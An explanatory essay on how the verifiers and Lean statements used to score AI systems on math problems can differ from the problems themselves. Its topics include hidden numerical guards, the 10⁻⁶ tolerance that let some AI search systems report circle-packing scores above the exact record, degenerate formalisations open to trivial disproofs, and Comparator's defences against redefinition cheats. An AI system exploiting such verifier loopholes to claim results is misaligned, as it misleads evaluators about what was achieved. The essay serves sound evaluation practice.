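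Method A, as the prompt describes it, cannot work, because it gives at most four singular points and the prompt requires eight. The symmetry flips the signs of some of the five coordinates, and the new surface's singular points come from the points it fixes on the smooth surface. The prompt requires these fixed points to be isolated, which leaves only symmetries whose fixed points in the surrounding space form a plane and a line. The smooth surface is the intersection of two quadrics, which meet the plane in two conics that share at most four isolated points. The surface can't meet the line, because it would not be smooth there.

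Method B probably fails too. The prompt makes its singularities so well behaved that the equations should lift to characteristic 0 with the same number of singular points, and the maximum there is also four. If this is right, only Method C could have worked. Epoch AI mentions none of this in its notice, so it may have had other reasons for the withdrawal.

The second problem, Epoch AI's *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one*, is to give an algorithm that decides whether a knot's unknotting number is one. The unknotting number is the smallest number of times one strand has to pass through another to turn the knot into a plain loop. The statement sets no time limit, and nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, so even a very slow one would be a breakthrough.

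The prompt in Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One* instead asks for a Python function that classifies 300 diagrams with at most 100 crossings. The function has to get all of them right within an hour, or 12 seconds per diagram on average. The verifier is stricter than the mathematical statement because it rejects correct algorithms that are too slow, and looser because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, a patchwork of ad hoc methods might pass. The prompt does state the time limit, so the solver knows about it.

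This kind of error is hard to catch in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes how the organisation tests its verifiers on solved variants of the problems and reviews the code, partly with AI. But nobody can test the verifier for an unsolved problem on a correct solution to that problem. If the verifier would reject every correct answer, the scores are the same as if the problem were too hard for every system.

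The computer's capacity can also act as a hidden condition. Epoch AI later removed a third problem, about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. The mathematical question has no such size limit. Epoch AI had warned that some of the objects it asks for might be too large to verify, and roughly estimated that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution a verifier could confirm.

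Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the July withdrawals as evidence that custom verifiers are error-prone. Their benchmark avoids custom verifiers by requiring proofs in Lean, but they warn that its scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and fail to formalise it.

There is no comparable count of wrongly rejected answers for mathematical construction problems, but software gives a sense of how common such errors can be. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI systems fix bugs in real programs, and tests check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 138 problems are 27.6% of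 the set, so even if all the others are sound, about one problem in six is flawed. Software tests may well be worse than mathematical verifiers, because a bug report in plain English leaves more open to interpretation than a definition does.

### Learning the rule from the score

A solver that gets repeated feedback can discover a hidden condition. Suppose a verifier rejects points that are closer together than some unknown distance between 10⁻¹⁶ and 1. The solver can submit two points 10⁻⁸ apart, see whether they pass, and then try the midpoint of the remaining range of exponents. Each attempt halves that range, so ten attempts determine the threshold to within 4%.

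AlphaEvolve can do this through selection alone. It selects programs by score, so those that produce thin triangles are eliminated, and after enough rounds the remaining programs may contain their own area check, possibly with a safety margin. They would then enforce a minimum triangle area, although the problem statement requires only that no three points lie on a line.

An experiment on graphs gives a hint of this. Georgiev and colleagues were looking for a graph in which every vertex has at least three neighbours but no cycle's length is a power of 2. Before counting cycles, their scoring code removed edges between vertices with more than three neighbours. AlphaEvolve learned to remove such edges itself, and its heuristics for choosing the order worked much better than the team's. This isn't conclusive, because removing spare edges would also make sense to someone who had read only the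 problem.

Learning a rule from the score is slow, though, especially when every violation gets minus infinity instead of a graded penalty. Georgiev and colleagues found in some experiments that a continuous score worked better than a discrete one.

Stating a fact in the prompt can be much faster than leaving the search to infer it from its scores. In another of their experiments, on Nikodym sets in a plane over a finite field with q elements, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets about q log q points smaller than the full plane, which has q² points. The team then told it that a saving of about q^(3/2) was possible. It immediately found sets that saved a constant fraction of this, and eventually several with the full saving. This was a hint about the answer rather than a missing condition, but it shows how much a search can gain from a fact stated in the prompt.

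### The case for leaving guards out of the statement

The main objection to writing the threshold into the problem is that it changes the question. The known values and bounds for the happy ending problem hold for all points in general position. If a statement adds "in the unit square, with every triangle of area at least ε", its answer may depend on ε, and results can't be compared directly with ninety years of literature.

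The new statement can even become vacuous. If we cut the unit square into vertical strips, with slightly fewer than half as many strips as points, one strip must contain at least three points. A triangle in a strip has at most half the strip's area, so n points in the square always form a triangle of area at most 1/(n − 2), counting flat triangles as area 0. With ε = 0.0001, no set of more than 10,002 points satisfies the condition, so "every such set contains a convex 20-gon" is vacuously true above that size. The classical lower bound for k = 20 is much larger, at 262,145 points.

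Guards also need to change more often than definitions do. A team might begin with a generous threshold, so that the search doesn't waste time on rounding errors, and lower it once the search has found promising sets. Later, the team can replace the guard with exact arithmetic. Together AI had to make its sphere-packing verifier more precise overnight, without changing the mathematical problem. Epoch AI likewise expected its verifiers to need further tuning. If the threshold were part of the problem statement, every adjustment would create a new problem.

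These are good reasons to keep the classical wording, but they don't justify keeping the guard secret. In the knot problem, the time limit was in the prompt but not in the mathematical statement. The happy ending problem could be handled the same way, with "general position" in the statement and the current thresholds in the prompt. If the team lowers a threshold during a search, it should also tell the system, because programs that have learned to avoid thin triangles may keep avoiding them after the verifier starts accepting them.

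## What a published result establishes when the two differ

Suppose a verifier enforces a minimum distance between points, but the problem statement doesn't mention it. If a search finds a record configuration, the record stands, regardless of what else the verifier would have rejected. But if the search finds nothing, such a configuration may still exist among those the verifier rejects, which seriously weakens any claim that there is none.

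In the table, S is again the set of objects the statement allows and A the set the verifier accepts.

| Claim | It carries over to the statement if | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| An object exists, or a maximum is at least x | every accepted object is a stated one (A ⊆ S), or somebody rechecks this object exactly | a looser verifier |
| No object exists, a search found none, or an AI system got a low score | the verifier accepts every stated object (S ⊆ A) | a stricter verifier |
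| The maximum is exactly x | both conditions hold | either |

Claims in the first row are easy to repair. If the authors publish the object, anyone can recheck it with better code, whatever bugs the original verifier had. A claim in the second row has no object to check, so the reader has to trust the verifier on everything the statement allows.

A failed search is also weak evidence that no better object exists, and weaker still if nobody knows how extensive the search was. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, pointed out that AlphaEvolve may have failed to improve some records because they cannot be improved. But the white paper covered more than 50 problems and stated only the 13 with improved solutions. Davis asked for the other statements too, along with the human time, number of attempts and computing resources behind each result. Georgiev and colleagues later reported their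 failures as well as their successes. A reader also needs to know what the verifier would have rejected before treating such a failure as evidence against a better object.

When the code enforces a condition that the statement omits, the published result may be true but trivial. Suppose a program searches for points at whole-number distances from each other, and its code rejects any set with three points on a line or four on a circle. It finds eight points, and the paper states only that there are "eight points in the plane at whole-number distances". This is true, but the points 1 to 8 on a line already prove it. The paper omits the stronger result, that the eight points are in general position, so a reader can recover it only from the coordinates or the code.

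For a claim about all configurations, omitting the nondegeneracy condition makes the statement false instead of trivial. The happy ending theorems, for example, are false without "no three on a line". This is probably the better of the two errors, because people tend to notice a false theorem.

Stating the condition fixes both problems, but it also changes the strength of the claim. A construction has to meet the added condition, so "seven cylinders can touch each other with every contact inside this cube" is a stronger claim than "seven cylinders can touch each other". A universal theorem then covers only the cases that meet the condition, so "eight cylinders cannot touch each other with every contact inside this cube" is weaker than "eight cylinders cannot touch each other".

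### Touching cylinders

A real case is the problem of how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai proved that seven can. In November 2025, it was still unknown whether eight can.

Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart. Georgiev and colleagues therefore had AlphaEvolve minimise a loss, the sum of (2 − d)² over all pairs, where d is the distance between a pair's axes. For seven cylinders the loss fell to the order of 10⁻²³. For eight it never got below 0.003. If a loss of 0.003 is spread evenly over the 28 pairs, each distance is off by about 0.01.

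They added one numerical guard, requiring all the contacts to lie in a cube of side 100. The usual formula for the distance between two skew lines divides by the sine of the angle between them. If the angle is 10⁻¹⁵, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the numerator becomes an error of 0.1 in the distance. Without the guard, a search could have tried bundles of almost parallel cylinders until all the computed distances happened to be near 2.

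The cube prevents this because at most three parallel cylinders can all touch each other, just as at most three equal coins can. A plane that cuts four almost parallel cylinders at right angles, halfway along their stretch inside the cube, meets their axes in four points at least 2 apart. Two of these points must be at least 2√2 apart. Their axes have to come within 2 of each other before they leave the cube, at most about 87 units away, so the angle between them must be at least 0.02 radians, or a little over one degree. Two or three cylinders can still be closer to parallel than this, but no four can all be.

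The cube also excludes legitimate configurations. Two axes at an angle of 0.001 radians that are 20 units apart in the middle of the cube are closest to each other about 20,000 units from there. Rescaling can't remove this limit, as it can for points in an unbounded plane, because the cylinders' radius is fixed. Shrinking the picture by a factor of 1,000 would bring the contact into the cube but reduce the radius to 0.001. So the verifier is stricter than the statement, and the evidence against eight cylinders applies only to arrangements whose contacts all lie in the cube.

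This probably doesn't weaken the evidence much, judging by the usual way of guessing the answer, counting unknowns and equations. Each axis takes four numbers to describe, and we subtract six from the total because moving or rotating the whole arrangement changes nothing essential. Seven cylinders therefore have 22 unknowns and 21 equations, one for each pair. Eight have 26 unknowns and 28 equations, so a solution would require some coincidence.

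The same count works for contacts that run off to infinity. In the limit of ever smaller angles, the axes behave like points moving across a plane at constant velocities, and each pair of points must pass at a distance of exactly 2. Eight points are described by 32 numbers, but seven of these don't matter because we can shift the plane (two numbers), rotate it (one), add a common velocity (two), and restart or speed up the clock (two). That leaves 25 unknowns for 28 equations, a slightly larger shortfall than before. This isn't a proof, since special symmetric arrangements can exist even when equations outnumber unknowns, but it gives no reason to expect eight cylinders outside the cube.

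The guard even makes the eight-cylinder result easier to interpret. Without it, the loss might get arbitrarily close to zero as the contacts recede, even if no exact solution exists. Inside the cube the contacts can't recede indefinitely, so if the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, some arrangement makes it exactly zero.

The cube doesn't weaken the result for seven cylinders, because all 21 contacts lie inside it, which is more than the problem requires. But the loss is still not zero. The distances differ from 2 by up to about 10⁻¹¹, so the arrangement, like the clustered polygons, would fail an exact check. A proof must also show that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one, which Georgiev and colleagues say existing techniques could do. They also note that AlphaEvolve needed only two hours, while one of the solutions by Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai took about four months of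 computer time and another took one month. This comparison slightly favors AlphaEvolve, since the older results came with a proof.

AlphaEvolve also found nine touching cylinders of different radii. In this version, d should equal the sum of the two radii, and the text needs a nondegeneracy condition, since nine lines through one point are nine cylinders of radius zero with a loss of zero. Requiring positive radii is enough for an exact solution but not for a numerical one, because nine cylinders of radius 10⁻¹³ around those lines have a loss of only about 10⁻²⁴. A minimum radius of 1 would fix this and exclude nothing essential, because we can scale up any arrangement until its thinnest cylinder has radius 1. But the minimum would again be a real restriction if it were combined with the cube.

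### Squares in a square

Some conditions make no difference to the answer. Erdős asked for the largest total side length of n squares packed into a unit square without overlapping. For n = k², a k × k grid of equal squares gives a total of k. He asked whether the maximum for k² + 1 squares is still k.

The side lengths of k² + 1 squares can add up to k whether or not the statement requires the squares to have positive size. If squares of side zero are allowed, we can add one to the grid of k² squares. If they aren't, we can replace a square of side a with two squares of sides a − ε and ε, placed in its opposite corners. These touch at one point and don't overlap, and their sides still add up to a. For k = 2, this turns four squares of side 0.5 into three of side 0.5, one of 0.4 and one of 0.1, with a total of 2.

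The same trick replaces any number of zero-size squares in any packing, as long as at least one square has positive size. Banning zero-size squares therefore changes which packings count but not the maximum, so the second row of the table requires more than is necessary. A verifier may reject some objects that the problem statement allows without affecting the claim, as long as for each one it accepts another that is at least as good. The condition alone doesn't show whether it is harmless, because the same ban determined the answer when the task was to cut a square into exactly five smaller squares.

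A numerical guard has a slightly larger effect. Suppose the verifier requires every side to be at least 0.01. We can replace each smaller square with one of side 0.01 split off from a larger square, which lowers the total by less than 0.01 per replacement. The guard could therefore exclude an improvement, but only a tiny one.

Baek, Koizumi and Ueoro proved that the maximum for k² + 1 squares is k if all the sides are parallel to those of the unit square. Because the theorem restricts the angle of the squares, it leaves open whether tilted squares could do better. Georgiev and colleagues list proofs without this restriction only for k = 1 and k = 2. A record packing with parallel sides, however, would also be a record for the general problem.

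AlphaEvolve's verifier allowed tilted squares. For 10, 17, 26, 37 and 50 squares, which are all of the form k² + 1, the search matched but didn't beat the known total of k. This is only weak evidence that one more square never helps, since AlphaEvolve missed some known packings of larger numbers of squares.

### Twenty-six circles and a millionth

For packing problems, the verifier's tolerance can be larger than the difference between two records. The most popular example is placing 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358627564136983, according to another coding agent's prompt in *CodeEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve's verifier allowed no overlap. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, came with a verifier that lets circles overlap or stick out of the square by up to 10⁻⁶. Several later systems adopted this verifier.

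Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, used the OpenEvolve check for their main run and scored 2.635983099011548. They then reduced every radius by 10⁻⁸, and the packing passed AlphaEvolve's strict check with a score of 2.6359828390115476. A separate run that used the strict check from the start took more attempts and reached only 2.63597770931127.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, treat packing with and without the tolerance as two separate tasks. Their best score was 2.6359857 with the tolerance and 2.63598308 without it. They got the second score by shrinking the radii slightly.

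The best exact figure comes from Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*. The packing agrees with the best one in Packomania, an online table of packing records, and its radii sum to 2.63598308491760778…

| Packing | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | No tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | not reported | 2.635862756 |
| Lange and colleagues, strict run | not reported | 2.635977709 |
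| Lange and colleagues, main run | 2.635983099 | 2.635982839 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.6359857 | 2.63598308 |
| Agarwal | not reported | 2.635983085 |

The three AI systems rank the same in both columns, with ThetaEvolve first, ShinkaEvolve second and AlphaEvolve last. But ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve beat the exact record only when we mix the columns and use their scores with tolerance.

The tolerance can add about 0.000016 to the sum of the radii. Suppose we stretch the exact packing about the centre of the square by one part in a million and then add half a millionth to every radius. No circle sticks out by more than 10⁻⁶, and no two overlap by more than 10⁻⁶, so (rounding aside) the packing passes. The sum is now 2.6359987, higher than every score in the table. Anyone could produce this "record" in a minute, with no new idea about packing circles.

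Shrinking every radius by 10⁻⁶ makes any packing that passes the tolerant check satisfy the exact constraints, and it lowers the sum of the radii by only 0.000026. AlphaEvolve's sum is about 0.00012 below the others, so they would still lead after this correction, as Wang and colleagues point out for their own results.

ThetaEvolve's lead over ShinkaEvolve is much less meaningful. Without tolerance it is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Lange and colleagues' repair took 10⁻⁸ off each of 26 radii, which lowered their sum by 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than the gap. A more careful repair would keep the centres fixed and use a linear program to compute the best radii exactly, and this might well close the gap. Wang and colleagues also say the two packings look alike, so the systems may have found the same one.

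The tolerance also affects a comparison within ThetaEvolve. Wang and colleagues tested whether continuing to train the language model during the search helps. With their larger model, the best score was 2.6359857 with training and 2.6359834 without. Both exceed the best exact packing known, so the difference probably reflects how well each run used the tolerance. The averages over three runs are more informative: 2.6359840 with training and 2.6359541 without. The tolerance is too small to explain that gap, which comes mostly from one run without training that ended with a worse packing. With three runs each, the gap could easily be luck.

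A looser verifier can still be useful for searching. Lange and colleagues got better results with the tolerant check and a repair than with the strict check throughout. This is acceptable under the first row of the table, as long as somebody rechecks the repaired object and reports that score.

### What counts as an exact check

A check with zero tolerance can still involve rounding. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) applied general-purpose optimisation software to several packing problems. Such software typically allows relative constraint violations of 10⁻⁶ and tends to exploit them, and some of the improvements they found were of about that size. They therefore set the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ and tightened the constraints so that a solution violating them by that much would still satisfy the originals. They then adjusted the results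 in high-precision arithmetic until every constraint held with zero tolerance in double precision. Two circles that overlap by 10⁻¹⁸ can still pass this check, which they describe as a statement about floating-point evaluation and not a proof.

Agarwal removes this last doubt by giving each coordinate and radius as a 50-digit decimal and treating it as an exact fraction. The program checks four inequalities per circle to confirm that it lies in the square. For each of the 325 pairs, it checks one more, comparing the squared distance between the centres with the square of the summed radii to avoid square roots. It checks all 429 inequalities with whole-number arithmetic.

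Agarwal's statement and *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) both require positive radii, while the model used by Berthold and colleagues allows a radius of zero. The maximum is the same either way. Circles can't fill a square, so a circle of radius zero could always be moved into a gap and enlarged, and a packing that contains one is never the best.

The preprint also proves that no packing of 26 circles has a sum above 2.7169. This is a claim of the second kind, and it covers every packing that the statement allows, whether or not a program tested it. The previous bound, from comparing areas, was 2.8768. The best packing could still be up to about 3% better than the record, a far larger margin than the differences in the seventh decimal place over which people compete.

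Rechecking sometimes exposes an error that shrinking some radii won't fix. The third autocorrelation inequality concerns f∗f, the convolution of a function f with itself. The problem is to find the largest constant C such that the largest absolute value of f∗f is always at least C times the square of the integral of f. Any single function gives an upper bound on C, and AlphaEvolve found one that seemed to give 1.4557. But as Wang and colleagues explain, the code took the largest value of f∗f first and the absolute value afterwards, so it ignored deep negative dips. If the values are 1 and −5, the statement's formula gives 5 and the code gives 1. With the correct formula, AlphaEvolve's function scores substantially higher than 1.4557, so it doesn't establish that bound. The function behind the earlier value of 1.4581 doesn't establish its bound either. With a corrected verifier, the best score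 Wang and colleagues reached was 1.4930.

### How to word the claim

The cases above suggest sentences like these, none of which comes from the papers:

- **An exact record:** "There are 26 circles of positive radius in the unit square, with disjoint interiors, whose radii sum to more than 2.635983084. A program verified this in exact rational arithmetic. We do not know whether the packing is optimal."
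- **A score with a tolerance:** "The search scored 2.635983099 under a check that allows errors of up to 10⁻⁶. After we reduced every radius by 10⁻⁸, the packing passed a check with zero tolerance and scored 2.635982839."
- **An approximate solution:** "We found seven cylinders of radius 1, with all contacts in a cube of side 100, whose axes are 2 apart to within about 10⁻¹¹. We have not proved that an exact solution lies nearby."
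- **A failed search:** "We found no eight cylinders of radius 1 with a loss below 0.003. We searched only for arrangements with all contacts in a cube of side 100."
- **A condition from the code:** "We found eight points at whole-number distances from each other, with no three on a line and no four on a circle."

If an abstract doesn't have room for all of this, it can leave the tolerance and the type of arithmetic to the main text, provided the headline figure is the one that passed the strict check. It still needs the words "no three on a line and no four on a circle", because without them it describes a trivial problem.

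## Formal statements and literal readings

When a search finds no counterexample, the reader has to trust the verifier on every object it rejected. A Lean proof that no counterexample exists requires much less trust. Equality between real numbers is exact in Lean, so clustering points gains nothing and there is no need to choose a minimum distance. But if the formal statement omits a nondegeneracy condition, no later step adds it.

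FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 conjectures from Bloom's website of Erdős problems, all open in August 2026. Each conjecture is a sentence in Lean, and an AI system has to prove either that sentence or its negation.

### A proof of the identical sentence

A program called Comparator judges the proofs. It comes from the organisation that develops Lean, which designed it to withstand deliberate cheating. Comparator takes a trusted file with the conjecture and an untrusted file from the AI system, and compiles each in a sandbox. It accepts the submission only if all of the following hold:

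- The theorem in the submission is identical to the conjecture in the trusted file.
- Every definition that the conjecture depends on is identical too.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.
- The proof passes when Lean's kernel checks it again from scratch.

The happy ending problem, #107 on Bloom's website, shows why the definitions matter. In the Lean version, f(n) stands for N(n), the number of points needed to guarantee a convex n-gon, and the conjecture is that f(n) = 2ⁿ⁻² + 1. A submission that redefined f(n) as 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 could prove this in one line. The rule about axioms stops a submission from assuming the result.

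Comparator applies the same tests to all 68 conjectures, and none of the tests involves points, graphs or numbers. A condition that excludes thin triangles, for example, would have to be written into the Lean statement, where every solver can read it. It could not be hidden in the checking code, as it could in the FrontierMath problems withdrawn in July, each of which had its own verifier. Two limits remain, though neither changes the question. A system can run out of budget ($300 and 72 hours per problem) before proving a true conjecture, and it is possible in principle that neither a conjecture nor its negation follows from Lean's axioms.

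Comparator can't compare the Lean statement with the English problem, so if somebody formalises the wrong problem, it will certify a proof of the wrong problem. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. An automatic pipeline produced the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of those against the original problem. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Conjectures* that the DeepMind library contains 2,615 statements, of which 1,029 are open conjectures.

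### Deleting one condition

A missing condition is especially harmful in this format, because a disproof counts as a solution. Without the condition, one degenerate object may disprove a conjecture about all objects or prove a conjecture that something exists, and the system then gets credit for resolving a famous problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom summarise each conjecture in a line of English. The table deletes one condition from six of these summaries.

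| Conjecture | Deleted condition | Degenerate case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| #7: some covering system has only odd moduli greater than 1 | greater than 1 | the single class "0 mod 1" contains every integer | trivial proof |
| #107: the happy ending problem | no three on a line | any number of points on one line | trivial disproof |
| #120: for every infinite set A of real numbers, some set of positive measure contains no copy aA + b | a ≠ 0 | the copy is the single point b | trivial disproof |
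| #672: the product of n, n + d, …, n + (k − 1)d is never a perfect power if k ≥ 4 | n and d have no common factor | 576 · 1152 · 1728 · 2304 = 24⁹ | trivial disproof |
| #713, part (i): for every bipartite graph G, ex(n; G) grows like cn^α with c > 0 and 1 ≤ α < 2 | G has at least two edges | if G is a single edge, ex(n; G) = 0 | trivial disproof |
| #952: some infinite sequence of distinct Gaussian primes has bounded gaps | distinct | 3, 3, 3, … | trivial proof |

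A covering system is a finite collection of remainder classes, such as the even numbers, that together contain every integer. Gaussian primes are the primes among the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers.

In #713, ex(n; G) is the largest number of edges that a graph on n vertices can have without containing G. If G is a single edge, this number is 0, because any graph with an edge contains G. If G has two or more edges, ex(n; G) grows at least linearly, as α ≥ 1 requires. When two edges of G share a vertex, joining the n vertices in pairs gives a graph with about n/2 edges that doesn't contain G. When two edges of G don't share a vertex, joining one vertex to all the others gives such a graph with n − 1 edges.

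The counterexample to #672 belongs to a large family. A progression that starts at k! and rises in steps of k! has the product (k!)ᵏ⁺¹. For k = 4, this gives 24 · 48 · 72 · 96 = 24⁵. The requirement k ≥ 4 has a different purpose. It rules out nondegenerate counterexamples such as 1 · 25 · 49 = 35², where the progression has length 3 and its terms have no common factor.

The one-line summaries also omit conditions that a mathematician would supply without noticing. The summary of #672 doesn't require d to be positive. If d = 0 and n = 1, the progression is 1, 1, 1, 1, its product is 1², and 1 and 0 have no common factor greater than 1. The summary of #7 doesn't require the moduli to be distinct, and without that condition the three residue classes modulo 3 cover the integers. These omissions are harmless in an English summary, since Adamczewski and Bloom treat the Lean statement as authoritative,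 but the Lean statement needs both conditions in some form.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 107*, the Lean documentation for #107, defines f(n) as the smallest member of the set of suitable N and includes "no three on a line" in its description of that set. Without those words, no N would be suitable for any n ≥ 3, so in ordinary mathematics f(n) would not exist. Lean would still require f(n) to be some number.

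### Division by zero and other conventions

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Where mathematicians leave an expression undefined, the authors of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, had to choose a value, and they usually chose 0:

```lean
example : (1 : ℚ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (0 : ℕ) - 2 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (4 : ℕ) / 5 = 0 := by norm_num
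example : sInf (∅ : Set ℕ) = 0 := Nat.sInf_empty
```

The second and third lines are about natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at 0 and division rounds down. The last line makes 0 the "smallest element" of an empty set. None of this leads to a contradiction, because the theorems include the necessary conditions. To cancel b in b · (a/b), for example, a user must first prove that b is not 0.

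These conventions can still change what a statement means. The theorem for #107 applies only to n ≥ 3. For n = 0, Lean would compute 2⁰⁻² + 1 as 2⁰ + 1 = 2, but f(0) is 0, so a version without the restriction would be false for a trivial reason. Google DeepMind notes that the statement is false or trivial below 3, depending on the details of the definitions. The same page includes a companion lemma that a suitable N exists for n ≥ 3. If none existed, Lean's usual definition of a minimum would make f(n) equal 0 by convention.

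A more serious error could occur in formalising #242, the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which states that for every n > 2 there are whole numbers 1 ≤ x < y < z with 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. Suppose the formaliser forgets to specify that these are fractions, so Lean uses natural-number division, which rounds down. For n ≥ 5, the left side becomes 0, and choosing 2, 3 and 4 for x, y and z makes every term on the right 0 too. For n = 3 and n = 4, the left side is 1, and 1, 2 and 3 work. The formal statement is then easy to prove, even though it still includes every nondegeneracy condition.

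Lean's convention that dividing by 0 gives 0 is sometimes harmless. Conjecture #68 is that the sum of 1/(n! − 1) over all n ≥ 2 is irrational. The sum starts at 2 because 0! and 1! are both 1, so the denominators for n = 0 and n = 1 would be 0. In Lean, we could start at 0 without changing the sum, since the two extra terms would be 0.

The effect of deleting a condition can also depend on how the formaliser writes a definition. Part (ii) of #713 conjectures that any exponent α arising in part (i) is rational. Deleting only "at least two edges" is safe, because a single edge still has no suitable c > 0. Deleting only "c > 0" is also safe, because ex(n; G) is never eventually 0 if G has at least two edges. But if we delete both, a single edge gives 0 ~ 0 · n^√2. Mathlib's definition of "~" requires the difference between the two sides to be negligible compared with the right side, which is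 true when both sides are 0, so √2 arises as an exponent and the conjecture is false. If the formaliser had instead required the ratio to tend to 1, the single edge would not be a counterexample, because Lean computes 0/0 as 0.

### Conditions that nothing satisfies

Adding a condition carelessly can be as bad as leaving it out. Here is a natural attempt at "no three on a line":

```lean
def NoThreeOnALine (S : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2))) : Prop :=
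  ∀ p ∈ S, ∀ q ∈ S, ∀ r ∈ S, ¬ Collinear ℝ ({p, q, r} : Set _)
```

The definition does not require p, q and r to be different. If S contains a point, we can choose it three times, and a single point lies on a line. So only the empty set satisfies the definition. The Python test for collinear triples avoided this because `combinations` never picks the same list entry twice.

With this definition, "any set of N points with no three on a line contains a convex n-gon" is vacuously true for every N ≥ 1. The smallest suitable N is therefore 1, but f(3) should be 3, so the conjecture as formalized is false. A system could submit a proof of this as a disproof of the happy ending conjecture, and Comparator would accept it. Adding the hypotheses p ≠ q, p ≠ r and q ≠ r to the general-position condition fixes the problem.

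Questions that ask for a value also have a degenerate answer. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, #508, asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. If the solver may give any expression as the answer, "the chromatic number of the plane" is correct and has a one-line proof. Similarly, a solver asked for a closed form could return the original infinite sum. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each of the possible values 5, 6 and 7. They did so because their benchmark accepts only proofs and disproofs, but the change also removes the circular answer.

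### Erdős #124 and the number 1

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem #124 in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on a forum for Lean users, whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was the right one. Bloom then explained that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

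The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of given bases, using each power of each base at most once. Each base d must be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) must add up to at least 1. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 meet these conditions because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

The two versions differ in whether 1 counts as a power. The version that Aristotle proved includes 1, since d⁰ = 1. In the harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, the powers start at d¹ or later. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor, because if they were all even, every sum would be even.

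With the 1s included, a short induction shows that we can reach every positive whole number, not just the large ones. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and suppose the next one is x. For each base d, the powers already on the list are 1, d, d², …, dᵉ⁻¹, where dᵉ is at least x. They add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the total T of the list is therefore at least x − 1. If we can already reach every number up to T with the listed powers, then adding x leaves no gap, and we can reach every number up to T + x.

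Without the 1s, each base contributes 1 less to the total, and the argument fails. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, we can't reach 5 or 6, and the question becomes whether only finitely many numbers are unreachable.

Erdős may not have meant to ask the easy version. He asked it alone, in two obscure problem collections published in 1997, the year after he died. Bloom guessed that he might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Aristotle did solve a problem that Erdős published, but the headline "Erdős problem solved" suggested something much harder.

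### Three readings of "density"

In #741, a single word is ambiguous. Let A be a set of positive whole numbers, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, can we always split A into two parts A₁ and A₂ such that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density?

The density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. This limit need not exist. For the set of numbers whose first digit is 1, the fraction keeps rising and falling between about 1/9 (for example, at N = 999) and about 5/9 (at N = 1,999). The upper density is the largest value that the fraction keeps coming arbitrarily close to, here 5/9, and the lower density is the smallest, here 1/9.

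In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on this problem and others from the Formal Conjectures library. The agent showed that the answer is no if "density" means the exact limit and yes if it means upper density. The question is still open for lower density, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. These answers are consistent because each reading changes both the assumption and the conclusion. With exact density, a split can fail just because one of the two limits doesn't exist.

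After each turn, Lean compiled the agent's proof sketch and returned any error message. But the agent could not learn from an error message that the poser had another kind of density in mind.

How people read the statements also affects the overall count. The agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the library and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these nine belong to only seven problems, four of which the agent resolved unambiguously. Besides #741, the exceptions are #12, where one of three parts remains open, and #138, where the agent settled only a variant. Four is therefore a better count of the Erdős problems solved than nine, which is the correct number of Lean statements resolved.

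### Fifty correct answers that missed the point

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the largest count of such mismatches. In December 2025 they gave the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia wrote solutions in ordinary mathematical language and checked them itself, and mathematicians graded those that passed.

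| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct as worded | 63 |
| Correct as worded, but not as intended | 50 |
| Correct as intended | 13 |

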